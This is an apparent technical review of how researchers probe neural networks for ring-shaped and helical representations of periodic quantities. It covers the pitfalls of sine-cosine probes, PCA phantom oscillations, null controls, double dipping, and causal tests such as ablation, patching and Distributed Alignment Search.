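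Plain bins gave low errors on some networks but failed intermittently on five others. With smoothed labels, all 80 training runs succeeded, probably because the labels encoded which bins were neighbours. However, Woehrer notes that softer labels differ from ordinary ones in other ways too.

These results don't transfer directly to probes, because the networks' own weights changed during training. For example, a linear probe would gain nothing from the phase-shifting coder, since the coder's three cosines are weighted sums of one sine and one cosine. A probe with 360 bins also needs 829,800 weights and constants for activations of length 2,304, compared with 4,610 for a sine-cosine probe. Smoothed labels are a further problem when the aim is to learn the shape of a representation, because similar weight vectors for neighbouring bins may come from the labels rather than the activations.

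The study also found that the binned methods had learned to use a false cue on the large dataset. JPEG compression leaves a faint grid of square blocks in a photograph, and the grid rotates with the photograph. On one network, saving the test images again after rotation raised the circular Gaussian's error from 3.13 to 23.45 degrees, while the unit vector's error rose only from 4.45 to 4.86. Woehrer therefore repeated the large-data experiment with training images saved again after rotation, and the table gives those results. The binned methods still did best on all three networks, but by smaller margins than on the small dataset.

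A square grid looks the same after every quarter turn, so it gives the angle only up to a multiple of 90 degrees. Woehrer stamped grids onto test photographs at an angle that conflicted with the picture. In two of the affected models, the predictions matched the grid's angle on 97% of images but still fell in the correct quarter of the circle on about 90%. These models used the picture to determine the quarter and the grid to determine the angle within it.

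### Which turn an angle belongs to

A position on a ring cannot show how many full turns came before it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that 370 degrees has the same cosine as 10 degrees. Their sines are also equal. If a network places whole numbers on a ring that repeats every 10, the number n sits at 36n degrees. The numbers 3, 13, 23 and 33 then all sit at 108 degrees, so even a perfect readout of this ring gives only the last digit.

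A second ring helps only if its period doesn't divide the first ring's period. The combined code of several rings repeats after the least common multiple of their periods, so periods of 2, 5 and 10 can't separate 3 from 13. Adding a period of 7 makes the code unique up to 70, and adding a period of 100 instead makes it unique up to 100.

A ring with a period of 100 can distinguish all the numbers from 0 to 99, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart. If each reading has a typical error of 5 degrees, this ring locates a number to within about 1.4, while a ring with a period of 10 locates the last digit to within about 0.14. Combining them gives both range and precision if the period-100 reading is off by less than 5 (18 degrees on its ring), but a larger error gives the wrong tens digit.

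A linear component can also separate the turns, and adding one to a ring makes a helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found evidence of both solutions in language models in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They ran the numbers 0 to 360 through GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and looked for repeating patterns in the activations after the first layer. The clearest high-frequency patterns had periods of 2, 5 and 10. The first principal component also rose roughly linearly for numbers up to 99, though over the full range it jumped at 100.

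They therefore modelled the activation for a number a as

h(a) = C·[a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)],

with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix C assigns a direction in activation space to each of the nine functions. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the result a generalized helix, because a number goes round several rings while advancing along one line. For whole numbers, the ring with period 2 is just two points, one for even numbers and one for odd. They chose the period of 100 partly because it was prominent and partly because people write numbers in base 10.

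The fit predicts the activation from the number, whereas a probe predicts the number from the activation. To test the fit, they gave GPT-J an addition problem with the wrong first number, replaced that number's activation with the helix's prediction for the right one, and measured how much the score for the right answer rose. At the best layer, the helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation and 6.83 for the four rings without the line. The line adds little here because a period of 100 already separates every number in the test. On three of five other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, the first nine principal components worked better than the helix, so the helix doesn't capture everything these models represent about numbers.

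Other probes learn the periods during training. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) describes a classifier for the numbers 0 to 999 whose weights for each activation coordinate must form a sine wave across the numbers. Training sets each wave's frequency, amplitude and phase. The periods that matter may reflect how people write numbers more than the concept being represented, since *Arithmetic in the Wild* reports that Llama uses base-10 addition even for cyclic concepts such as months.

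### Periodic patterns and readable rings

A pattern that repeats every ten numbers doesn't guarantee that a probe can read the last digit. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every language model examined. The same peaks appeared in older word embeddings and even in a simple count of how often each number occurs in text.

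The strength of the signal at period 10 depends on how far apart the average embeddings are for numbers ending in 0, 1, 2 and so on, not on how much these groups overlap. Even an ordinary number line from 0 to 999 has some signal at period 10, since numbers ending in 7 are on average 7 larger than numbers ending in 0. But the last digits run from 0 to 9 a hundred times along the line, and a linear classifier can only cut the line into ten intervals, so it can get at most 10.9% of the digits right, compared with 10% by guessing. Fu and colleagues prove more generally that the signal can be arbitrarily strong while linear accuracy stays arbitrarily close to chance.

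This also happens in trained networks. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a linear probe for the last digit scored 85 on a transformer but near 0 on an LSTM trained on the same text, although the LSTM had the stronger signal at period 10. The LSTM's embeddings varied so much among numbers with the same last digit that the groups for different digits overlapped.

Fu and colleagues also tested directly for a ring. Their circular probe maps each number's embedding to a point on a circle and assigns it to the nearest of ten fixed directions, 36 degrees apart. On new numbers, the probe was 84% accurate for a model trained to add numbers of up to nine digits, but only 11% for one trained on up to three digits. A ring with the digits in a different order could also fail this test, but ordinary ten-way classifiers were near chance for the second model too.

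The difference probably comes from how the models split numbers into tokens. Each token holds up to three digits, so adding nine-digit numbers requires the model to add chunks and wrap the result at 1,000. Since 10 divides 1,000, this encourages a code for the last digit. In the three-digit task, every sum fits into one token and never wraps.

Probes may find a readable ring for the numbers in a problem but not for the answer. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports that in a small Llama model fine-tuned on arithmetic, probes could read the last digits of both numbers being added but found hardly any trace of the last digit of their sum.

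Conversely, a probe can read a periodic quantity even when the activations have no separate ring for it. If an activation contains a precise enough estimate of a count, the count's position in a cycle of ten can be calculated from that estimate. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) controls for this by computing the sine and cosine from a linear readout of the count, then checking whether a direct sine-cosine probe does better. Late in the network, the direct probe could read the period-10 position in every model tested, but it beat the control in only two.

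### Unwrapping a path over time

When readings come in a sequence, their order can be used to recover the missing full turns. Suppose successive angles are 340, 355, 10 and 25 degrees. Between the second and third, the position moved either 345 degrees backwards or 15 degrees forwards. Choosing the smaller step gives 340, 355, 370 and 385 degrees. In general, one replaces each angle θₜ with θₜ + 360Mₜ, choosing the integer Mₜ that brings it closest to the previous unwrapped value. Topologists call this procedure path lifting.

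In *Topological Decoding of Grid Cell Activity via Path Lifting to Covering Spaces*, Yao and Yoon (2025) reconstructed animals' movements from the activity of grid cells, neurons that are active at regularly spaced places. A group of cells with the same spacing repeats its pattern across the floor, so their joint activity lies on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, where two angles specify a position. Yao and Yoon computed the angles without labels, using cohomology, and then unwrapped each one over time to reconstruct the movements.

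In simulations, the reconstructed paths closely matched the true ones. The test on real data used recordings of 111 cells from a rat exploring a square box 1.5 metres wide for 21 minutes. The full reconstructed path had the wrong overall shape, but 20-second pieces were much better, with an average error of 9.5% of the box's size. Yao and Yoon shifted, rotated, stretched and sheared each piece to fit the true path before measuring the error, which makes any reconstruction look better. The 9.5% is therefore better judged against the average error for pieces matched to the wrong part of the path, which was 23.7%.

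Path lifting fails when the angle changes by more than 180 degrees between readings. If the true angle advances by 200 degrees, path lifting takes the smaller step, 160 degrees backwards, and every later position is wrong by a full turn. Noise can cause the same error when a step is close to 180 degrees. These errors accumulate along the path, which may explain why the short pieces were accurate while the full path was not. Yao and Yoon suggest that combining groups of cells with different spacings could recover absolute position, much as combining several periods does for numbers.

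Speech models also produce activations in a natural order. *Deep Speech Representations Track Word Timing along a Low-Dimensional Circular Trajectory* (2026) reports that these activations make about one rotation per word. It uses R² to measure how steadily the angle advances with the elapsed fraction of the word, and a separate score to measure how much of a full turn is complete by the end. The second score is needed because a steady half-turn would also have a perfect R². An ordinary R² works here because the angle accumulates from the start of the word and doesn't jump back to zero partway through.

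Numbers in unrelated prompts have no such order. A model that reads 3 in one prompt and 13 in another doesn't pass through the numbers between them, so there is no path along which to unwrap the phase. Sorting the prompts by number would create one, but that requires the labels the readout is supposed to recover.

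## When a probe finds the shape it assumes

Researchers train a sine-cosine probe for weekdays to place the seven days around a circle. If its output forms a circle, the training worked, but this isn't evidence that the network has a weekday ring, because the circle was already in the targets. Label-free methods have no targets, but they can still produce loops and waves that come from the method itself or from the researcher's choice of components to plot.

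### Seven means and 360 rings

Let μ₁, …, μ₇ be the average activations for the seven weekdays. They are affinely independent if the six differences μ₁ − μ₇, …, μ₆ − μ₇ are linearly independent, so that no mean lies in the flat space through the other six. In 2,304 dimensions, a little noise is enough to make this true. A linear map can send six independent vectors anywhere, so for any seven points t₁, …, t₇ in a plane there is a matrix W with

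W(μᵢ − μ₇) = tᵢ − t₇ for every i.

Adding the constant b = t₇ − Wμ₇ gives Wμᵢ + b = tᵢ, which is a perfect fit.

This argument holds for any order of the days. Seven days, like the seven head-direction cells, can be arranged around a circle in 360 orders if we ignore starting point and direction. The probe can fit all of them with an R² of 1, including those that put Thursday between Sunday and Tuesday.

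Testing the probe on new sentences does little to reveal this problem. If the probe has found directions in which sentences about the same day barely differ, a new sentence about Tuesday will land near whatever point the probe assigned to Tuesday. A probe fitted to the days in a scrambled order can therefore score as well as one fitted to the real order, so a high score shows only that the network represents the seven days differently from one another.

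Engels and colleagues reduced the activations to five principal components before fitting their weekday probes, a method that *Arithmetic in the Wild* describes as particularly effective for small datasets. Seven points in five dimensions can't be affinely independent, so some orders no longer fit exactly, but the restriction is weak. If the seven means are reduced to k components, the average R² over all 360 orders is k/6, because the targets for seven days vary in six dimensions and the components can match only k of them. The average is 0.33 for two components and 0.83 for five, so a ring that scores 0.9 with five components is only slightly above the average over all orders.

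### Leaving out a day

A stricter test leaves out every example of one day, fits the probe to the other six and checks where the missing day lands. Suppose first that the network has no ring and the seven means are all equally far apart. Many weight matrices fit six days exactly, and the usual choice is the one with the smallest weights, which ridge regression approaches as its penalty shrinks. This minimum-norm solution gives no weight to directions in which the six training means don't differ. If Sunday is the missing day, its mean is equally far from the other six, so along the remaining directions it sits at their average, and the probe outputs the average of their targets. Seven evenly spaced points on a circle centred on zero add up to zero, so the other six targets add up to −t₇, where t₇ is Sunday's target, and the output for Sunday is −t₇/6. Sunday lands on the opposite side of the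 circle at one sixth of the radius, an error of 180 degrees. The same happens to every day in all 360 orders.

If the means lie on a flat ring in the right order, six days are more than enough to determine how the ring's plane maps onto the target plane. The probe then places Sunday in its correct position at full radius.

Real rings fall between these cases because they bend through further dimensions. Let v₁, v₂ and v₃ be the variances of the waves with one, two and three cycles per week. The missing day then lands at

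t₇ · [1 − 3.5/(1 + v₁/v₂ + v₁/v₃)].

Equal variances give −1/6, as before. If the three waves have amplitudes of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the variance ratios are 4 and 9, and the day lands in the right direction at 75% of the radius. The direction is right once the slow wave has 25% more variance than each of the others, so a correct direction is weak evidence that the ring dominates. The length of the output shows how far it dominates.

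An open path can also do well on this test. For example, each day's mean might differ from the previous day's by a step of equal length, at right angles to all earlier steps, so that the path only moves away from its start between Monday and Sunday. When Wednesday is held out, the probe still places it halfway between the targets for Tuesday and Thursday, in exactly the right direction at 62% of the radius. Only Monday and Sunday are placed in the wrong direction. Each lands on the target for its one neighbour along the path, 51 degrees off, and the average error over the week is 15 degrees. The error for each day is therefore more informative than the average, since large errors at two adjacent days suggest that the probe has joined the ends of an open path.

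For quantities that vary continuously, splitting the data into training and test sets needs as much care, because neighbouring examples are nearly identical. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) uses probes to read out an ideal observer's beliefs about the hidden state of a process from a language model as it reads a sequence the process generated. The main experiment trained each probe on a random 20% of positions in a window and tested it on the rest. One variant trained on a contiguous block instead, and another tested on a different sequence. Across 240 combinations of model and process, the median R² at the best layer fell only slightly, from 0.986 for the random split to 0.970 for the block and 0.976 for the new sequence. For Qwen3.5-9B on one slowly changing process, however, R² fell from 0.88 to 0.64 for the block and 0.74 for the new sequence. One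 explanation the paper offers is that 1,000 consecutive positions didn't cover enough of the shape for a probe to learn it.

### Control tasks and shuffled orders

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the random-label control that Belinkov describes. For a probe that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, the control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label and uses it wherever the word occurs, so "walk" might always be labeled an adjective. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Linear probes were more selective than small neural networks and nearly as accurate on part-of-speech tagging. The neural networks were more accurate at the harder task of predicting grammatical links between words, but dropout, the usual remedy for overfitting, often failed to make them more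 selective.

The weekday version of a control task gives each day a random place on the circle. A linear probe fits this control as well as it fits the real week, so its selectivity is zero, for the same reason as in the seven-means argument. The control becomes useful when the researcher also holds out a day and compares the held-out error for the real order with the error for each of the 359 others. If the real order has the lowest error, the p-value is 1/360, or about 0.003. Twelve months have almost 20 million orders, so the researcher has to use a random sample of them.

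Selectivity has its own problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control is an unnatural task. In real text "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control it has one label regardless of context, so the best strategy is to memorise a list and guess the most common label for new words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity was misleading. Its method, which gives the model the probing task as a prompt, scored 74.48% on the control, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. That would make it the least selective probe tested, though other evidence in the paper suggested otherwise. The paper questions the assumption that representations contain no information about random labels, since an activation that identifies a word is enough to look up its label. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description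 Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels given the activations, including the bits needed for the probe, and reports that this measure needs less tuning.

A good control randomises one thing and preserves the rest. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would work when transplanted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising position. The first control gave all activations at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from position. The second shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but removed any link between an activation and its own outcome. All 50 probes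 in the main analysis beat the second control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they used information beyond position.

Many studies shuffle labels across individual examples instead. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026), for instance, permutes the belief attached to each activation, refits the probe with the same settings and tests it on unshuffled data. This control tests whether the activations and beliefs correspond at all. It would be too easy to beat for weekdays because it also destroys the link between each activation and its day. A probe could beat it even if the days formed seven unrelated clusters.

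*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which studies how models explain people's behaviour in short stories, controls for surface wording by training the same kind of probe on counts of three- to five-character sequences from the text instead of activations. It also keeps some types of scenario out of the probe's training data, since a probe could otherwise recognise the setting. Another control is to probe an untrained network. *Inside the Loop* (2026) did this on a task that required following a chain of permutations, and the probes stayed within 0.008 of chance. Probes on random layers did much better on Alain and Bengio's digits, where the answer was already visible in the input.

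With few examples, the researcher's choices can also overfit. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) had 100 prompts and a probe with 8,192 inputs, enough to fit any labels. It used nested cross-validation, which chooses the penalty on an inner split and computes the score on outer data not used for that choice. A permutation test then measured how often probes trained on shuffled labels scored as well.

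### Shapes that nobody fitted

Measuring the shape in the activations before fitting any map to a target avoids the circular argument. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) does this by computing the similarity between every pair of days and comparing the resulting table with the one expected for a ring. If the mean activations for the seven days are equidistant, every pair has the same similarity, so the table can't match a ring whatever order the days are placed in.

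*Context Is King* (2026) used RSA on rings that a prompt had imposed on familiar concepts, and tested the match for significance. Across eight models, the strength of the imposed ring rose with the models' accuracy at naming neighbours on it (rank correlation 0.83). A fitted probe, the flatness of the ring under PCA and a topological test for a loop also agreed with RSA. These measures aren't fully independent because they use the same activations, but only the probe was fitted to the ring.

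Labels can help prepare the data without assuming the answer. In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) trained recurrent networks to track a running product of permutations of five objects. Partway through training, the networks had sorted the 60 possible products into 20 groups of three. Zhang and Li used the true group labels to average the activations for each group, then looked for the directions along which the averages differed most. Twenty unrelated averages would need 19 dimensions, but in four of the six networks three were enough, and the averages sat almost exactly at the corners of a regular dodecahedron. Pairwise inner products confirmed this shape, which no step of the analysis had assumed.

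### Waves without oscillation

PCA can also create the shape it seems to discover. Shinn showed in 2023 that it turns smooth data into waves even when nothing in the data oscillates, and called these waves phantom oscillations. To see why, suppose that the covariance between the activity at times i and j depends only on the gap between them, so that it equals c(i − j). Multiplying this table by a cosine wave gives

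Σⱼ c(i − j) cos(ωj) = cos(ωi) · Σₘ c(m) cos(ωm).

The wave keeps its shape and is only multiplied by a constant, so it is a principal component with that constant as its variance. This is exact if time wraps round and roughly true for a long recording away from its ends. In smooth data, c falls off slowly, so the constant is largest for slow waves, which are therefore the leading components. *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped* uses the same property of the covariance table to explain the neat curves that PCA produces from high-dimensional paths.

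A random walk in many dimensions is the simplest example. Its first principal component is half a cosine cycle, its second is a full cycle, and component k accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variance, or 61%, 15% and 7% for the first three. Plotting the first against the second gives a parabola. Plotting the second against the third gives a fish-shaped curve whose closed loop covers the middle two thirds of the walk. *the purposeful drunkard* warns about such plots of activations tracked across a language model's layers, because each layer adds an update to the previous activations. If the updates are random, the plot still looks orderly even though the processing has no pattern.

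Small shifts in timing have a similar effect. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* considers neurons that all respond with the same bump of activity z(t), each at a slightly different time. For neuron i, with strength aᵢ and a small shift τᵢ,

yᵢ(t) = aᵢz(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t).

The true response has one dimension, but PCA finds a second component shaped like the bump's slope. As the bump rises and falls, the slope goes from positive to negative, so plotting the slope against the bump's height traces a closed loop.

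Konstantin (2012) demonstrated the effect of larger shifts with a short program. It makes a list of 250 numbers from 50 random values, each repeated five times, and creates 1,000 copies shifted by random amounts. Numbers pushed off one end re-enter at the other. PCA of the copies returns sine and cosine waves. The ring is real in the sense that the amount of shift is cyclic, but it isn't evidence that the original list repeats.

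*Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) places phantom oscillations among several illusions of this kind. A round cloud, a set of separate clusters and a line drawing of a dinosaur can all have the same principal components. More elaborate methods can mislead too. For example, jPCA, which looks for rotations, has found them in data that contained none.

Karkada and colleagues use the same mathematics to explain the month ring. They predict that plotting any two components of the month representations gives a Lissajous curve, the path of a point whose two coordinates are sine waves, and such curves appear in embeddings trained on Wikipedia. A wavy plot can therefore come from either a real cycle or mere smoothness. The months form a ring because December's statistics resemble January's. The distances between the original activations can show this directly.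 On a ring, distance from January rises until July and then falls, whereas on a random walk it tends to keep growing.

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) had to address this problem in *From Neurons to Neutrons* after finding a helix in networks trained to predict properties of atomic nuclei. Phantom oscillations have a different frequency in each component, with more variance in the slower ones. The nuclear components also had structure that smoothness alone would not produce, such as a split between even and odd numbers of protons. Networks restricted to a few leading components kept most of their accuracy, so those components are unlikely to be meaningless, though components can carry useful information even when smoothness has shaped them into waves.

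### Which null data expose a phantom

To estimate how often a method finds rings by accident, a researcher can run it on null data, which contain no ring. The estimate depends on what else the null data lack. Shuffling the time points removes any cycle, but it also removes all smoothness, so even a random walk, which has no cycle, easily scores as more ring-like than the shuffled data.

Several experiments reported that people's attention switches rhythmically between objects several times a second, based on comparisons with time-shuffled data. A critic reanalysed 23 published time courses, 11 of which had shown a significant rhythm, and found that none remained significant when compared with smooth random noise. Re, Tosato and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity about periodicity repeats perpetually*, replied that shuffling correctly tests whether the data have any structure in time, and that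 a further step can separate periodic from non-periodic structure. Both sides can be right about shuffling, since data can have structure in time without having a rhythm.

A common smooth alternative is the first-order autoregressive process

xₜ = a·xₜ₋₁ + noise,

where a is the correlation between neighbouring time points in the real data. Noise of this kind, often called coloured noise, drifts but has no preferred cycle. *Monte Carlo SSA Detecting irregular oscillations in the presence of coloured noise* builds a test on it, generating many artificial datasets and running the same decomposition on each. An apparent oscillation has to be stronger than those the noise produces.

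The table sets out what the main kinds of null data can and can't rule out.

| Null data | What they preserve | What can beat them without a ring |
|---|---|---|
| Labels shuffled across examples | The activations and the mix of labels | Seven unrelated weekday clusters |
| Days placed around the circle in random order | The clusters | An open path in the right order |
| Time points shuffled | The activity at each moment | Any slow drift |
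| Smooth noise | The correlation between neighbouring moments | A response that recurs at each event |
| Event times borrowed from another recording | The real activity and its drift | Any response to the events, cyclic or not |

### Double dipping

A label-free fit can still leak labels if a researcher uses the labels to choose what to report. Neuroscientists call using the same data for both selection and the final test "double dipping", a problem Kriegeskorte and colleagues brought to wide attention in 2009. The selected result looks stronger than it is because selection favours results that noise happened to improve.

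Suppose a recording contains 250 cycles, and a researcher measures how consistently each principal component rises and falls with them, using the mean resultant length of the component's phase over the cycles. This averages 0.06 for pure noise, but the best of 100 noise components will typically reach about 0.14. A researcher who compares that best component with the average noise component would conclude that it follows the cycle. Comparing it with the best of 100 noise components instead accounts for the search. Searching several layers or all pairs of components widens the gap between the best and average noise results. Selection can also leak label information into a truth probe if researchers score both directions against the labels and keep the better one.

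Cross-validation doesn't prevent the problem if selection happens before the split or if related material falls on both sides of it. Kim (2026), in *Stimulus-Driven Leakage in Naturalistic Neuroimaging*, describes a version of the second case in brain imaging and notes that the field's conventions can make it hard to detect.

### A clock for conversation turns

An exploratory study of how a small Llama model represents turn-taking has all of these problems. A researcher generated 50 conversations of five rounds each, where a round is a user turn followed by an assistant turn, and recorded activations from layers 7 to 13 of the model's 16. The researcher assigned each token a phase, which runs from 0 to 0.5 over the user's turn and from 0.5 to 1 over the assistant's, and wanted to know whether the model tracks progress through a round along a line, like a progress bar, or around a circle,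 like a clock.

A linear probe for the phase and a sine-cosine probe did about equally well. By itself, this result is consistent with a helix but also with several other shapes. The test set was 20% of the tokens. Unless these came from conversations not used for training, each test token had close neighbours in the training set.

The researcher then ran PCA and plotted pairs of components, colouring each token by its phase. At layer 12, one pair gave a noisy oval with the colours in order around it. The researcher found this more striking because the analysis supposedly used phase only to colour the plot. PCA was label-free, but the choice of components wasn't. The researcher resampled the tokens in each round to space them evenly by phase, which requires knowing where every turn begins and ends, then used a Fourier transform to pick out components that completed one cycle per round with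 consistent timing. When the two most consistent components at layer 13 didn't give a colour wheel, the researcher also required the pair to be about 90 degrees out of phase. A clock has these properties, so the researcher was selecting pairs that looked like one.

To answer this objection, the researcher ran a control that permuted the activations among the tokens, left the turn boundaries in place, and repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair. The probes then did no better than predicting the mean, the scores for the pairs fell drastically, and the best plot showed only noise. Because the control repeated the search, luck in choosing among many pairs is an unlikely explanation for the original result. The control also shows that the resampling doesn't create a colour wheel out of unstructured activations.

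But the permutation removes every connection between an activation and its place in the conversation, so slow drift or any difference between user and assistant text would pass this control. Two components can meet both selection criteria without rotating. Suppose one is 1 throughout the user's turn and −1 throughout the assistant's, while the other stays at 0 for the user and rises steadily from −1 to 1 as the assistant replies. Their strongest waves both have one cycle per round and are exactly 90 degrees out of phase. In a plot, the user's tokens sit at a single point and the assistant's lie on a straight line opposite it. With enough noise, this too becomes an oval with its colours in order. The researcher rejected a simple switch between speakers because the linear probe's predictions rose smoothly during the assistant's turns, but that doesn't rule out a switch combined with a component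 that tracks progress through the reply.

Positional encoding is another possible source, as the researcher acknowledged. Llama models mark a token's position by rotating parts of the vectors that attention compares, with different parts rotating at different speeds. If most rounds have similar lengths, one of these rotations may complete about one turn per round, and the Fourier analysis could pick up its effect. Round lengths varied a good deal, but perhaps not enough to prevent this. The scrambled control can't rule it out because scrambling destroys position along with phase.

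One could separate the two by shuffling phases only among tokens at the same position in different conversations, as the study of transplanted reasoning did with its labels, or by giving each conversation the turn boundaries of another. If the oval is just as strong after either change, it has little to do with turns. To tell a clock from a switch with a progress bar, one can look at the assistant's tokens alone. On a clock, the component that separates the speakers should move away from its starting value until about the middle of the reply and return by the end, while on a switch it should stay constant.

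## Whether the model uses what the probe reads

A ring can pass every test of its shape even if the network doesn't use it to produce answers, as GPT-2's poor results on calendar questions suggest. To test whether a network uses a ring, researchers edit the part of the activation that the probe reads and check whether the output changes as predicted.

### Three ways to edit an activation

Ablation deletes the part of an activation that lies in a chosen subspace. If the rows of U are k perpendicular unit vectors spanning that subspace, the activation x becomes x − UᵀUx. If accuracy then falls, either the network relied on something in the subspace or the edit did other damage, for example by setting the component to zero when later layers may never normally receive that value. Mean ablation reduces this risk by setting the component to its average over many prompts.

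It's also hard to interpret an ablation that has no effect. The network may hold a second copy of the information, or the deleted direction may contain little of it. The second can happen because a linear probe's weight vector w often points in a different direction from u, the direction in which the activation moves as the probed value changes. If w and u are 80 degrees apart, deleting w leaves 98% of the movement.

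Patching replaces a component with one from another prompt. With h_o the activation for the original prompt, h_c the activation for the other prompt, and R a matrix whose perpendicular unit columns span the subspace, the patched activation is

h = h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o).

Suppose the original prompt asks which month is two months after April, and the other prompt asks which is six months after October. If the subspace holds the starting month, the patch should change the answer from June to December. This prediction is more specific than a loss of accuracy, and the new component is one the network itself produces.

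Patching can still mislead when researchers search for the subspace that works best. Suppose the activation along direction a varies with the month but doesn't affect the answer, while the activation along a perpendicular direction b affects the answer but never varies with the month. Patching along either direction alone would not change the answer. But if the two prompts differ by δ along a, patching along the diagonal (a + b)/√2 moves the activation by δ/2 along each direction, so the answer can change.

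Steering adds a multiple of a chosen vector v to the activation x, giving x + αv. It shows that v can influence the output at strength α. A large α may push the activation far outside its normal range, and the network's response there may reveal little about how it works on ordinary text. It helps to check whether the output is still a sensible answer to the question.

### Distributed Alignment Search

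Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) uses optimisation to find a subspace for patching. Researchers write down how they think the task works, for example that the answer is the starting month plus the number of months. They then freeze the network and train R so that patching the starting month makes the network give the answer this hypothesis predicts. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of patches on test prompts that produce the predicted answer.

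DAS is supervised. Its labels are the answers the network should give after each swap, and computing them requires the true values in both prompts. It can only locate variables that a researcher has already proposed.

### A date probe that the model can do without

In *When and How Long?*, Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026) asked language models how many days lie between two dates, such as 15 March and 22 June. At layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B, a sine-cosine probe recovered the day of the year with an R² of 0.981. The unedited model answered 42% of the questions correctly. Deleting the probe's subspace lowered accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points, while deleting a four-dimensional subspace found by a variant of DAS reduced it to zero.

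The table shows how much accuracy the model lost when the researchers deleted various subspaces at this layer. All have four dimensions except the one built from 50 sparse autoencoder features. INLP repeatedly fits a linear probe and removes its direction, and LEACE aims to remove everything a linear probe could use.

| Subspace deleted | What determined it | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Chance | 0.04 |
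| Sine-cosine probe | True dates | 0.6 |
| INLP | True dates | 0.0 |
| LEACE | True dates | −1.0 |
| Largest principal components | Spread of the activations | 18.5 |
| 50 autoencoder features | Label-free dictionary, then correlation with the date | 11.5 |
| Gradient | Sensitivity of the correct answer to small changes | 5.0 |
| DAS variant | Effect of deletion on the correct answer | 42.0 |

The INLP and LEACE results make it less likely that the probe simply missed part of a linear date signal that the model needed.

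Deleting the DAS subspace had a similar effect in three other models. Accuracy fell from 44% to 0% in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, from 51% to 0% in Qwen 2.5 7B, and from 51% to 6% in Gemma 2 9B, while deleting random subspaces lowered it by at most 0.2 points on average. Fadnavis and colleagues also tried two other tasks on Gemma 2 2B. For single-digit addition, deleting the probe's subspace did not lower accuracy, while deleting the DAS subspace lowered it by 68 points. For distances along a number line, deleting the probe's subspace raised accuracy by 6 points, while deleting the DAS subspace lowered it by 20.

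A high probe score can mean little. In a further experiment, the date probe had an R² of 0.956 on Pythia 1.4B before the model was trained, when its weights were still random.

### The readout-mediator angle

Fadnavis and colleagues call the DAS subspace the mediator, and measure how far it lies from the probe's subspace, the readout. For two single directions, this is the ordinary angle between them. For two k-dimensional subspaces, take the closest pair of directions, one from each, then the closest pair at right angles to the first, and so on. This gives k principal angles. If U_P and U_M have perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two subspaces as their rows, the cosines of these angles are the singular values σᵢ of U_P U_Mᵀ. The readout-mediator angle is their average:

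θ̄ = (1/k) Σ arccos σᵢ.

The angle between the two subspaces was 87.9 degrees for k = 4 in Gemma 2 2B, about what it would be for two random subspaces. The squared coordinates of a random unit vector in d dimensions add up to 1 and are equal on average, so the vector's squared cosine with any fixed direction averages 1/d. With d = 2,304, a typical cosine is about 1/48, so a typical angle is about 88.8 degrees.

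For two random k-dimensional subspaces, the squared cosines add up to k²/d on average. With k = 4 and d = 2304, this is 0.0069, and a typical angle is arccos √(4/2304), or 87.6 degrees. The observed sum was 0.0056, well within the range for random subspaces (p = 0.68).

The probe's subspace therefore overlaps with the DAS subspace no more than a random one does. But in so many dimensions, we should expect an angle near 90 degrees unless something aligns the subspaces, and such an angle doesn't show that a subspace is irrelevant. The largest principal components were 86.7 degrees from the DAS subspace, and deleting them caused a drop of 18.5 points. Deleting the gradient subspace caused a drop of only 5 points, although it was slightly closer, at 85.3 degrees.

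This can happen because deleting U changes the activation's coordinates in the mediator by U_M UᵀUx, so a small cosine can matter if the activation x is large or varies a lot along U. Fadnavis and colleagues prove that the squared cosines limit the damage, but the proof assumes that activations vary equally in every direction. In their data, the average activations for the 365 days varied mainly along about 12 directions.

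They also report a specificity ratio, which divides the DAS loss by the average loss for random subspaces. The ratio was 1,050 in Gemma 2 2B, but it is very unstable because the random loss was only 0.04 points, with a standard error of 0.19. The difference between the two losses, 42 points, is a better measure.

### What the collapse leaves open

The variant of DAS in these experiments searches for the subspace whose deletion does the most harm, instead of swapping values between prompts, so the method itself accounts for part of the collapse. The paper describes the training as minimising the negative log-probability of the correct answer, but it reports final values around −105, and a negative log-probability can't be below zero. The optimisation must have been lowering the correct answer's probability.

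A value of 105 is also far worse than the roughly 12.5 that a model would score by spreading its probability evenly over Gemma's 256,000 or so tokens. After the deletion, none of the answers began with a whole number, although a model that had only lost track of the dates should still guess one.

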